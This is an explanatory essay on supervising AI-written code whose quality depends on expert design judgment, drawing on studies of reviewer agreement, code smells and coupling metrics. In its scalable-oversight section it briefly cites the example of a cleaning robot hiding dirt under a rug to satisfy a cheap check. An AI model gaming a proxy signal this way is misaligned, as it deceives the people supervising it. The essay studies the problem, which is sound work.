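# Overseeing AI Outputs That Depend on Expert Design Judgment: The Case of Software

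## Why correct code can still be badly designed

Software design is how programmers divide a program into parts and how those parts depend on each other. Two programs with different designs can look and behave the same to users, yet a new feature may take a day to add to one and two weeks to add to the other. Maintainability is how easily people can understand, correct and extend a program. It matters because most programming consists of changing existing code.

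*Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (Fowler, 2019) distinguishes external quality, which users notice, such as a clear interface or a lack of defects, from internal quality, which includes the program's design and is hidden from them. Martin Fowler, a software author, imagines two flight-delay trackers that work equally well, one with neat code on sale for $10 and the other with tangled code on sale for $6. The extra $4 brings no benefit on the day of purchase, but over the following months the neat program gains features every week while the tangled one barely gains any.

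AI systems now write code faster than people can review it, and developers judge those systems largely by whether the code passes tests. Tests can miss poor internal quality, which often takes an experienced programmer to notice. Supervising this work is difficult because expert attention is scarce and expert verdicts are hard to verify, which is a problem for AI safety as well as for software engineering.

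### What tests check and what they leave open

A test suite is a set of automatic checks that run a program to see whether it behaves as its developers expect. A check for an online shop might put two items in a basket and compare the total with the known answer, and anyone can rerun it in seconds.

Tests can misjudge even correctness. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of coding tasks from the AI coding company Cognition, explains that incomplete tests pass faulty programs and overly specific tests fail correct ones, for instance by demanding the exact wording of an error message. Better tests reduce both errors, but they still can't assess design, because two programs that behave identically get the same results on any test of behaviour, however different their structure.

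*Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) describes refactoring as changing a program's internal structure to make it easier to understand and modify, without changing its observable behaviour. Programmers run the tests before and after. If the results match, the restructuring has probably broken nothing, but the tests don't measure whether the code has become easier to understand or modify.

To decide when code needs refactoring, programmers look for code smells, which are signs of a possible design fault. Beck and Fowler, who popularised the idea, list 24 of them, including duplicated code, overlong functions and classes that have grown too large. They decline to set a maximum length because, in their experience, "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition".

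On shared projects, developers use that intuition during review. Someone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed change for others to examine. A maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, decides whether to merge (accept) it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used benchmark for AI systems built from this process. It contains 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system edits the project's code, and the edit succeeds if tests that failed before the original human fix now pass and tests of existing behaviour still pass.

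### One small program, two designs

A small shop needs a program that adds up an order and emails the total to the customer. Version A puts everything into one class. A class is a named bundle of data (fields) and operations on that data (methods).

```python
# Version A
class OrderDesk:
    def __init__(self, mail_server):
        self.items = []
        self.mail_server = mail_server

    def add_item(self, name, price):
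        self.items.append((name, price))

    def total(self):
        return sum(price for name, price in self.items)

    def connect(self):
        self.mail_server.open()

    def send(self, address, text):
        self.mail_server.deliver(address, text)

def checkout(basket, address, mail_server):
    desk = OrderDesk(mail_server)
    for name, price in basket:
        desk.add_item(name, price)
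    desk.connect()
    desk.send(address, f"Total: {desk.total()}")
```

The methods `add_item` and `total` use only the field `items`, while `connect` and `send` use only `mail_server`. (`__init__` is setup code that runs when the program creates the object.) Version B splits the class in two, keeping each field with the methods that use it.

```python
# Version B
class Order:
    def __init__(self):
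        self.items = []

    def add_item(self, name, price):
        self.items.append((name, price))

    def total(self):
        return sum(price for name, price in self.items)

class Mailer:
    def __init__(self, mail_server):
        self.mail_server = mail_server

    def connect(self):
        self.mail_server.open()

    def send(self, address, text):
        self.mail_server.deliver(address, text)

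def checkout(basket, address, mail_server):
    order = Order()
    for name, price in basket:
        order.add_item(name, price)
    mailer = Mailer(mail_server)
    mailer.connect()
    mailer.send(address, f"Total: {order.total()}")
```

Both versions would pass a test that calls `checkout` with a pen priced at 4 and a book priced at 6, uses a stand-in mail server, and checks that one message reading "Total: 10" goes to the right address.

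*Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) describes the difference in terms of coupling and cohesion. Coupling is how strongly one part of a program depends on others. When it is strong, a programmer cannot safely change one part without looking into another. Cohesion is how closely the contents of one part belong together. As a rough check of cohesion, the paper suggests describing the part's purpose in a sentence; if the sentence needs more than one verb, the part probably does more than one job. For example, `OrderDesk` prices an order and sends email, but this work can be split between `Order`, which prices the order, and `Mailer`, which sends email.

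Now the customer asks for text messages as well as email. In version B, a programmer writes a new class, `Texter`, with its own `connect` and `send`, and adds a few lines to `checkout`. `Order` and `Mailer` don't change. In version A, the obvious place for the new code is `OrderDesk`, next to the email code. The class gains two methods and a field for the phone gateway, and its set-up code now requires a gateway as well as a mail server, so every piece of code that creates an `OrderDesk` has to change. If the shop has a page that only displays the running total of a basket, that page already had to supply a mail server it never used, and now it must supply a phone gateway too. In version B, the same page uses only `Order` and needs no edit. A programmer working on version A could avoid some of this by placing `Texter` beside the old `OrderDesk`, but the message code would then be in two unrelated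 places.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a program that forms every rotation of each line of text by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. One design divides the program by processing step (read, rotate, sort, print). In the other, each part hides a design decision from the rest, such as how lines are stored in memory. Parnas noted that the two could conceivably be identical once translated into runnable form, but they differ in how much of the program must be modified when something changes later.

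| Decision that changes | Parts to edit, design by processing steps | Parts to edit, design by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | One |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | One |
| Storing an index of the rotations | Three | One |
| Sorting everything in advance | At least two | One |

Parnas argued from an example rather than from measurements. Parnas chose the list of changes, and called the view that the second design is also easier to understand a "subjective judgment". Parnas later found a design error in the second design, which fixed the order of the rotations and so needlessly ruled out some later versions of the program.

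AI systems produce the same kind of difference on a smaller scale. In one task that Lu and colleagues describe, a model had to route every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` writes, the first line will go to the new destination and the rest will still go to the error stream.

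### When the simpler version is better

For four short methods, version A may well be the right choice. A newcomer finds everything in one place, and if the shop only ever sends email, the split in version B saves no work. Fowler (2015) argues in *Yagni* ("You Aren't Gonna Need It") that building for needs that may never come takes work, delays more urgent features, and adds complexity that everyone must work around in the meantime. Fowler estimates at least a two-in-three chance that a feature built ahead of time is unnecessary, citing a Microsoft finding that only a third of carefully planned features improved the measures they aimed at. That finding concerns features that users see, so it applies only loosely to class structure. Fowler also exempts work that keeps code easy to change, and one could defend version B as that kind of work.

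*The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, a post that Beck let a model draft, argues that the case for waiting to build structure still holds when AI can write the code quickly. Structure built too early commits the programmer to a guess, and a wrong guess does just as much harm when the code takes no effort to type. An AI system can produce an elaborate framework in moments, but its owner will understand it less well because they didn't write it.

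The choice depends on how many changes lie ahead. Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives an example in which a feature takes six days in a tangled program and four in a tidy one, and tidying takes five. For one feature, tidying first takes nine days instead of six. For three similar features, it takes 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 days instead of 3 × 6 = 18, so tidying first saves time from the third feature on. Fowler adds that nobody can estimate such figures with much accuracy, and that messy code can stay as it is if nobody needs to modify it. Brikman (2025), in *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout*, makes a similar exception for start-ups that throw away much of their code every few weeks. A reviewer who prefers version B is therefore predicting future changes as well as describing the code.

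### Where a signal for design could come from

To train an AI system or compare it with others, developers need a score or verdict that ranks one output above another. Tests provide this for correctness, but judgments of design have to come from experts, metrics or how much effort later work takes.

Experts can weigh a project's conventions and its likely future, but their time is expensive. The maintainers who created the FrontierCode tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, according to Lu and colleagues. That comes to more than 6,000 hours for all 150 tasks.

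A static metric is a number that a tool computes from the text of a program without running it. It takes almost no effort to compute and gives the same result every time. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy, et al., 2026) uses two static metrics. One rises as a program's complexity becomes concentrated in a few complicated functions, and the other rises as duplicated or wordy lines accumulate. Measures of coupling and cohesion are also static metrics. We need empirical evidence to tell whether any of these metrics captures what an experienced reviewer means by good design.

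The effort needed for later changes is the signal closest to the purpose of design. Orlanski and colleagues observe it by making AI agents extend their own programs as the requirements change. In one of their problems, an agent writes a tool that searches Python code. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python-specific logic into the first version faces rewrites at both stages. Outside a benchmark, this effort can take months to show, and it depends on which changes people request. `OrderDesk`, for example, looks fine until someone wants text messages. A change may also be slow because the requirement is hard or the programmer is inexperienced.

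### Why volume matters as well as difficulty

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI work they could not judge well, or in such volume, on their own. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasises difficulty, and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) starts from a shortage of time, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under a rug.

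Software design raises both problems, and the volume problem is already acute. An experienced maintainer can often judge one pull request well but cannot judge hundreds. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, an open-source data-processing project, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Opening a pull request used to take real effort, which Lamb saw as a sign of commitment and answered with a careful review. With AI tools, creating one takes much less effort than reviewing it.

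Companies face the same imbalance. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the amount of code in each change rose by 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases would mean roughly three times as much code to review per developer. The share of changes that reviewers reach within 24 hours is falling.

Having AI reviewers read the code is an obvious response, but the early evidence for it is weak. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may have adopted the tools first. The study also found that human reviewers were shifting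 towards high-level concerns such as design and intent, where tests help least.

Training increases the number of judgments needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that human oversight of very powerful models will cost too much to apply to every action, even where people could judge each one. Developers can use a cheaper AI judge instead, with some loss of accuracy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests combining a few careful evaluations with many cheap ones and learning when the cheap ones can be trusted. In software design, the careful evaluation is usually an expert's opinion, so this approach depends on how much experts agree.

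## How far experts agree about software design

Expert judgment is a useful standard for AI-written code only if a second expert would usually give the same verdict. Otherwise, a design score partly reflects the reviewer's tastes, and an AI system trained on that score learns them. Experts who agree can still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken idea of what makes code easy to change.

Researchers usually measure agreement by showing several people the same piece of code. Some researchers ask whether the code has a particular fault, and others ask for a grade. Agreement ranges from almost none to nearly as much as among ski-jumping judges, depending on the question.

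### Correcting for agreement by chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 classes and flag the ones that do too much. Each flags 10 classes, and 4 of those are the same. Each reviewer therefore flags 6 classes that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 84. They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 classes, or 88%.

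Most of that agreement comes from classes that neither reviewer flagged. If each had flagged 10 classes at random, the chance of both flagging a given class would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance of both passing it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree on 82% of the classes without any skill at all. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

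Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. Here they achieved a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Raw agreement of 88% can correspond to very different values of kappa.

| Classes each reviewer flags (of 100) | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |
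| 10 | 4 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 87% | 0.08 |

Kappa also falls when faults are rare, even if the reviewers are just as skilled. Suppose two reviewers each independently catch 80% of faulty classes and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. Their kappa is 0.58 if half of all classes are faulty, but 0.33 if only 5% are. At the 5% rate, 1,000 classes would include 50 faulty ones, and each reviewer would flag 40 of those and about 48 sound classes. More than half of the flags would be false alarms, and the two reviewers' false alarms would rarely fall on the same class. A low kappa can therefore come from poor judgment or from rare faults, and a value from one body of code may not hold for another.

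Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. For each class, it takes the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If three of five reviewers flag a class, three pairs agree that it is faulty and one pair agrees that it is sound, so 4 of the 10 pairs agree. The average of this share over all classes replaces the observed agreement, and the agreement expected by chance depends on how often the group as a whole gives each verdict.

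### Asking whether a fault is present

*Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* (Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues, 2021) tests how far evaluators agree on two well-known code smells. A God Class does or controls too much of a program's work, as `OrderDesk` would if the shop kept adding duties to it. A method has Feature Envy when it works mainly with another class's data, as a method in `Mailer` would if it read the prices from `Order` and added them up.

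In an online survey, 92 people from 20 countries judged whether each of five classes from Apache Lucene, an open-source search library, showed God Class, Feature Envy, both or neither. They had short definitions of both code smells. Their agreement on God Class narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their agreement on Feature Envy was far from it. When the researchers left out the one in five respondents who had no experience with smells, the result for God Class became significant, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.019, where zero means no more agreement than chance.

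Five classes are a small sample, and about half of the respondents described themselves as beginners or as having no experience with smells. Nearly a tenth finished the survey in under five minutes. Alkharabsheh and colleagues read each non-significant result as an absence of agreement, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that. Still, the 92 raters agreed very little about these five classes, with a kappa of about 0.02, though they might have agreed more about others.

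Automatic detectors also gave conflicting results. The same researchers ran five of them on 12,587 classes from 24 projects. Only 24 classes were flagged as God Classes by all five, while one tool, JDeodorant, flagged 856 that no other tool did. When the researchers pooled the tools' results on the five Lucene classes with the judgments of the 92 people, kappa for God Class was 0.014.

In *Are You Smelling It?*, Hozano and colleagues (2018) collected over 2,700 judgments from 75 developers on examples of 15 code smells and found low agreement on all 15.

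A yes/no answer leaves out part of what a reviewer thinks. Two developers may both think a class is somewhat too large, but only one may call it a "God Class" because they draw the line in different places. Asking them to grade the problem shows how far apart their views are.

### Asking for a grade

The largest of these studies to use grades is Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner's *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020). They recruited 70 professionals, including developers, software quality analysts and researchers, to rate Java classes from nine projects. Raters used a four-point scale, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", to respond to five statements: that the code was easy to read, that its meaning was clear, that it was complex, that it should be split up, and that it was maintainable overall. The final dataset has 519 classes, each rated by at least three people,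 which gives 2,872 pairs of ratings in which two people judged the same class.

| Difference between two experts' ratings of the same class | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Any difference on any of the five statements | 73.4% |
| More than 5 points in total (over 1 point per statement on average) | 17.2% |
| More than 10 points in total (over 2 points per statement on average) | 1.2% |

The 73.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because a one-point difference on a single statement is enough to count. If answers to the five statements were independent and pairs of experts matched on each one 77% of the time, about 73% of pairs would still differ on at least one. The answers tend to be correlated, so the actual matching rate was probably somewhat lower than 77%. The 17.2% figure is more informative because it counts only the pairs, roughly one in six, whose difference could change a decision about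 the code.

None of these percentages is corrected for chance. *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction* (Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues, 2023) reports kappa, which is. It compares an average expert with the consensus of all the experts who rated a class. On the four grades of overall maintainability, the expert matched the consensus 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53 and an average squared error of 0.41. If no expert was ever more than two grades out, about 26% of verdicts were one grade out and only about 4% were two. Ordinary kappa counts a one-grade miss as heavily as a three-grade miss, so it understates how consistent graded ratings are. But each expert's own vote helped to form the consensus, which makes the match look closer. The 0.53 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.019 for God Class, which measures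 agreement between individuals.

Turning the four grades into a yes/no verdict brings back the problem of rare faults, because the consensus rated 78% of the classes as maintainable. The F-score combines the share of an expert's "maintainable" verdicts that are correct with the share of maintainable classes the expert identifies. The average expert scores 0.88 on it, barely above the 0.87 for a program that calls every class maintainable. The difference in skill is clear on a measure that gives equal weight to maintainable and unmaintainable classes, where the expert scores 0.83 and the program 0.50. A project that reports only how often its reviewers approve maintainable code could miss that they rarely catch unmaintainable code.

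Mäntylä (2005), in *Two Experiments on Subjective Evaluation of Code Evolvability*, compared several questions about the same code. In one experiment, about 45 students rated 10 methods from a small family-tree program. They scored three code smells from 1 to 7 and then said, on a five-point scale, whether they would refactor the method. In the other experiment, another 36 students answered only the refactoring question and explained their answers. Mäntylä measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares how raters rank the items. A harsh rater and a lenient one can agree perfectly if they put the methods in the same order.

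| Question | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| Does the method have too many parameters (inputs)? | 0.82 |
| Is the method too long? | 0.78 |
| Does the method show Feature Envy? | 0.24 |
| Would you refactor it? (first experiment) | 0.35 |
| Would you refactor it? (second experiment) | 0.40 |

For comparison, Mäntylä calculated W for five judges scoring 50 jumps at a ski-jumping World Cup event and got 0.89. The students came close to that when they could see a fault at a glance. They agreed much less about whether to change the code, which is the decision a maintainer has to make. The refactoring results correspond to an average rank correlation between pairs of students of about 0.34 in one experiment and 0.38 in the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The students looked at only ten short methods, so the exact values may not apply to professionals reviewing whole pull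 requests.

### Clear cases and borderline ones

Agreement depends on the code as well as the people judging it. Mäntylä's methods ranged from 9 to 84 lines and from zero to six parameters, so they were easy to rank by length. The same students would probably have agreed much less about ten methods of 25 to 35 lines each.

Schnappinger and colleagues also grouped classes by their static metrics and took extra classes from the small, unusual groups, because a random sample would have contained few very good or very bad examples. The wider range made the dataset more useful for training software to recognise bad code, but it probably also raised agreement above what reviewers would reach on typical classes.

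Bertrand and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a class is sound except for one method that is slightly too long, so some experts give it the top grade and others the one below. Merging the top two grades into "maintainable" removes that disagreement, but a new one appears at the boundary between "maintainable" and "not maintainable". In the dataset, 203 of the 519 classes (39%) have a consensus grade just above or just below that boundary, where a one-grade difference changes the verdict.

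Experts can also disagree about a class because it mixes good and bad features. Schnappinger and colleagues examined one such class, which two experts rated 13 points apart out of a possible 15. It contained both simple and complex methods, and its documentation was good but its variable names were hard to understand, so each expert could point to real features of the code. Averaging their ratings would make the class look uniformly mediocre.

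Agreement also depends on the type of fault. Alkharabsheh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 34 students and developers always recognised God Classes as a problem, while their opinions on Feature Envy varied more than on almost any other smell. This fits Mäntylä's results but is hard to reconcile with the near-zero agreement on God Class in the Lucene survey. Perhaps people agree about blatant examples and the five Lucene classes were less obvious.

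Disagreement among experts makes it difficult to use them to compare AI outputs. A single expert can probably tell a tangled program from a tidy one, but two competent solutions to the same task are much closer in quality. Once a model writes reasonable code most of the time, a developer needs comparisons between solutions that are this close.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Vague definitions may explain some of the disagreement, but they can't explain all of it. Three of the 46 students in Mäntylä's first experiment volunteered that they had not fully understood Feature Envy, and Alkharabsheh and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of 85 professional developers had never heard of code smells. But students also disagreed when asked "Would you refactor this method?", which is easy to understand. Those who had received definitions of three smells and a 20-minute lecture agreed no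 more (0.35) than those who had received neither (0.40), although the two experiments differed in other ways.

Written criteria affect what reviewers notice. One of Mäntylä's methods had six parameters and was in the wrong class. When 36 students explained in their own words whether they would refactor it, 17 complained about a long statement, 2 noticed that the method belonged elsewhere, and 1 mentioned the number of parameters. Yet students who had been looking for long parameter lists agreed strongly about which methods had them. Some disagreement therefore arises because reviewers look for different things, and a checklist could reduce it. But it could also lead reviewers to agree about parameters while they all overlook the misplaced method.

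Experience seems to explain little of the disagreement. In the Lucene survey, people with more than five years' experience agreed slightly about God Class, with a kappa of at most 0.044. On Feature Envy, it was people who rated themselves inexpert who agreed slightly. Alkharabsheh and colleagues suggest that experienced developers have learned to recognise excessive size, while newer ones remember their courses on coupling and cohesion. However, they ran more than 100 tests on different groups, and at the usual threshold about five in 100 would be significant by chance. Hozano and colleagues found no consistent effect of background or experience. In Mäntylä's experiments, the students' backgrounds explained at most 9% of the variation in refactoring decisions, though students differ less in experience than professionals do.

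The highest agreement in the Lucene survey was among Europeans, with a kappa of 0.18 for God Class. The researchers attributed this to their recruitment, since they had contacted companies in Europe and people who had written articles on smells, most of whom were European. If so, the result reflects shared training or interests more than geography. Schnappinger and colleagues found something similar within one company, where 9.9% of pairs differed by more than five points, compared with 17.2% overall. People at the same company may have learned the same standards or known the same kind of software. The researchers say they would need more ratings of each class to separate personal preference from familiarity with the subject.

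The effect of knowing a particular system is even harder to isolate. In *Subjective Evaluation of Software Evolvability Using Code Smells*, Mäntylä surveyed 12 of the 18 developers at a small Finnish software company about 23 smells in parts of the program that they knew. The two developers who had been there longest reported fewer signs of several faults, including oversized classes and Feature Envy. They may have understood why the code was the way it was, written much of it themselves, or grown used to it. Two people are too few to tell these explanations apart. The raters in the Schnappinger study had no such knowledge, because they saw each class on its own with only its place in the project's folders. They still disagreed, so unequal knowledge of the system can't be the only cause of disagreement.

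Reviewers may also differ in which future changes they expect, such as whether the shop will ever want text messages. Schnappinger and colleagues defined maintainability as the estimated effort of future maintenance, but neither they nor Mäntylä told raters which changes to imagine. A simple experiment would give half the reviewers a list of planned changes and see whether they agree with each other more than the rest do. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is about the code and how much is about the project's future.

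The remaining possibility is that reviewers hold different standards, each of them reasonable. There is fairly good evidence that individual reviewers have stable standards. At the Finnish company, one developer's smell scores for two parts of the program averaged about 2.7 on the seven-point scale, while a colleague's averaged about 4.2. The gap was nearly the same for both parts, which suggests that one was simply a harsher judge. In the Schnappinger data, 24 pairs of experts gave identical answers on readability, clarity, complexity and size but different answers on overall maintainability. They either weighed the same qualities differently or considered something the other questions left out.

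*Developers' perception matters* (2022) used machine learning to predict how 63 individual developers would judge 10 kinds of smell, and most of the techniques worked well. A developer's verdicts can be predicted only if they follow some consistent rule, so the disagreements between developers were not mere carelessness. Hozano and colleagues similarly found that agreement depended on the rules of thumb developers used.

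A study could measure carelessness directly by asking the same people to rate the same code twice, some weeks apart, but none of these studies did. Practical decisions do vary on a second look. When maintainers reviewed human-written patches that projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Researchers also can't tell from the ratings alone which standards are reasonable. They would have to compare the ratings with how much work later changes took.

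### Combining several judgments

When experts disagree, a project can collect several verdicts and combine them. The experts in the Schnappinger study were not available to discuss their ratings, so the researchers calculated a consensus. They used a method that Dawid and Skene had developed for problems such as several doctors giving different diagnoses of the same patient. It estimates the right grade for each class and the reliability of each expert together:

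1. Each rating gets a starting weight. A rating that contradicts itself, for example by calling a class unreadable, unclear and very complex but easy to maintain, gets no weight, and a suspiciously fast one gets less than full weight.
2. The weighted votes give a probability for each possible grade of each class.
3. Comparing each expert's ratings with these probabilities shows how often the expert departs from the consensus, and in which direction.
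4. The method recalculates the probabilities with more influence for the reliable experts, then repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.

As a simplified example, suppose a class can only be graded maintainable or unmaintainable, and both grades are equally likely beforehand. Two experts who are each right 60% of the time call it maintainable, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it unmaintainable. The weight for "maintainable" is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018, and the weight for "unmaintainable" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The probability that the class is unmaintainable is 0.152 / (0.018 + 0.152), or 89%, so the method grades it unmaintainable even though most of the experts called it maintainable.

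*On Machine Learning Assisted Software Maintainability Assessments* (Schnappinger, 2023) reports that the most probable grade for overall maintainability had a probability of at least 90% for 65% of the classes. The lowest was 44%, for a class whose probability was spread over three grades. Schnappinger warns that the values would have been different if another expert had taken part. They also depend on the assumption that every class has one right grade. The method can correct for someone who is always one grade too harsh, but it can't detect when a lone dissenter has seen a problem that everyone else missed.

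For a plain average, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much extra raters help. It uses reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items. Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.4. Then 40% of the variation comes from the code and 60% from the rater or chance. Averaging three independent raters leaves the 0.4 unchanged but cuts the rest to 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, so the reliability of the average is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. In general, for *k* raters who each have reliability *r*:

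reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

| Raters | Reliability of the average, if one rater has 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

A starting value of 0.4 is realistic for some design questions, since it is close to the average correlations of 0.34 and 0.38 between students' refactoring decisions. For other questions, the starting value is much lower. Fleiss' kappa for yes/no verdicts is close to the reliability of a single rater, so with the kappa of 0.02 found for God Class, about 98 raters would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.67. No project could use that many for routine review. Even five raters per pull request would be a lot for Apache DataFusion, whose 500 open pull requests would need 2,500 reviews.

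The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Developers often learn from the same books and colleagues, so they may make the same mistakes, and agreement on a mistake raises measured reliability just as agreement on real quality does. Suppose a quarter of the apparent reliability of 0.4 is really a shared taste, such as a dislike of long methods that cause no trouble. With five raters, the formula still gives 0.77, but real quality accounts for only 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.12) = 0.58 of the variation in their average rating. Adding more raters can't raise that share above 0.75.

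The smell detectors in the Alkharabsheh study are an extreme example of this. Three of the six tools in the first experiment, inCode, inFusion and iPlasma, agreed almost perfectly. The company behind inCode and inFusion had grown out of the research group that built iPlasma, and all three tools used the same techniques. Counting their results as independent would give those techniques triple weight. Similarly, five raters from the company whose employees disagreed less than other raters may add less information than five people from different companies.

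Discussion is another way to combine judgments, and it can bring out facts that only one reviewer noticed. The evidence that it improves agreement is mixed, and comes from reviews of research papers. In *Can we evaluate the quality of software engineering experiments?*, Kitchenham and colleagues had eight reviewers assess four papers with a nine-question checklist. Agreement was poor when they worked alone and much better when they assessed the papers jointly. But in a later, larger experiment by the same group, teams of two or three agreed less than individuals did. Discussion also makes reviewers' errors less independent, so when two reviewers agree after talking, a project can't count their verdicts as separate votes.

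## Whether coupling and cohesion metrics match expert judgment

Static metrics are an easier alternative to collecting several expert opinions. Coupling and cohesion are natural things to measure because programmers have used them to explain good design since the 1970s, but the scores help only if they match what experienced developers mean by those words.

Researchers have compared metrics with people's ratings of code and checked whether metrics improve when a developer tries to improve a design. Some metrics match the ratings fairly well for extreme examples. They are much worse at detecting deliberate improvements, which are closer to what a maintainer judges in a pull request.

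### Counting dependencies and shared fields

The best-known design metrics come from Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer of MIT. In *Towards a Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design*, they drew on measurement theory and the insights of experienced developers. Most later work uses the definitions in their *A metrics suite for object oriented design*, a 1992 working paper that became a journal article in 1994.

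Coupling Between Objects (CBO) is the number of other classes to which a class is coupled. Two classes are coupled if a method of one uses a method or field of the other, and each coupled class counts once, no matter how many calls there are.

Lack of Cohesion of Methods (LCOM) compares every pair of methods in a class. If *P* is the number of pairs with no field in common and *Q* is the number of pairs that share at least one field, then:

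LCOM = *P* − *Q* if *P* is larger than *Q*, and 0 otherwise

A high LCOM score means low cohesion. `OrderDesk`, the class that prices orders and sends email, has four methods apart from its set-up code, which form six pairs. `add_item` and `total` share the field `items`, and `connect` and `send` share `mail_server`. The other four pairs share no fields, so LCOM is 4 − 2 = 2.

After the split into `Order` and `Mailer`, each class has two methods that share a field. Both classes score 0, so version B is better on this measure. But the calling code now depends on two classes instead of one. If `checkout` belonged to a class, that class's CBO would rise from 1 to 2, but `checkout` is a free-standing function, so CBO doesn't count the extra dependency.

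Now suppose a programmer keeps `OrderDesk` whole and adds a method that gets it ready for the next customer:

```python
    def reset(self):
        self.items = []
        self.mail_server.close()
```

This method uses both fields, so it shares a field with each of the four older methods. The class now has ten pairs of methods, of which six share a field and four don't. Since 4 − 6 is negative, LCOM is set to 0, the same perfect score as after the split. But the class still does two jobs, so the design is no better. It is arguably slightly worse, because one method now ties those jobs together.

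Even without `reset`, a tool that counts the set-up code `__init__` as a method gives the original `OrderDesk` an LCOM of 0, because `__init__` also touches both fields.

### Coupling that calls don't show

CBO is a structural metric, so it depends on the calls and field uses written in the code. Classes can also be related without calling each other or using each other's fields. Suppose the shop adds `Texter` beside `Mailer`. Neither class calls the other, but if the shop decided to retry failed messages, it would probably have to edit both.

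In *An Empirical Study on the Developers' Perception of Software Coupling*, Bavota, Dit and colleagues (2013) compared four kinds of coupling between pairs of classes. One kind, which they call logical coupling, uses a project's commits, the saved sets of changes that make up its history.

| Kind of coupling | What the researchers measured | `Mailer` and `Texter` |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Calls between the two classes in the code, weighted by the number of parameters | None |
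| Dynamic | Different calls between them while the program runs | None |
| Semantic | Similarity of the words in their names and comments, from 0 to 1 | High, because both use words such as "connect" and "send" |
| Logical | How regularly the two classes change in the same commit | High, if developers usually edit them together |

Each measure needs different information. Dynamic coupling depends on which features someone tries out, and the researchers' test runs reached between 66% and 86% of the statements in each program. Logical coupling needs a history of changes, so no one can compute it for a program that an AI system has just written. In ArgoUML, a diagramming tool with about 1.8 million possible pairs of classes, only 180 pairs changed together often enough to count. Semantic coupling linked more than a million pairs, mostly weakly.

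### Comparing metrics with ratings

Bavota and colleagues studied which measure is closest to developers' own sense of coupling, using three Java programs: ArgoUML, the drawing framework JHotDraw and the text editor jEdit. For each measure, they chose the two most coupled and two least coupled pairs of classes, which made 16 pairs per program. Sixty-four outsiders rated the pairs from all three programs on a scale from 1 (not coupled) to 5 (strongly coupled). Twelve developers who had worked on the programs rated pairs from their own.

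Outsiders gave their highest ratings to the pairs with the highest semantic coupling. The table shows how many points higher, on average, they rated those pairs than the top pairs on each of the other measures. All nine differences are statistically significant.

| Program | Compared with top structural pairs | Compared with top dynamic pairs | Compared with top logical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgoUML | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
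| JHotDraw | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| jEdit | 1.53 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

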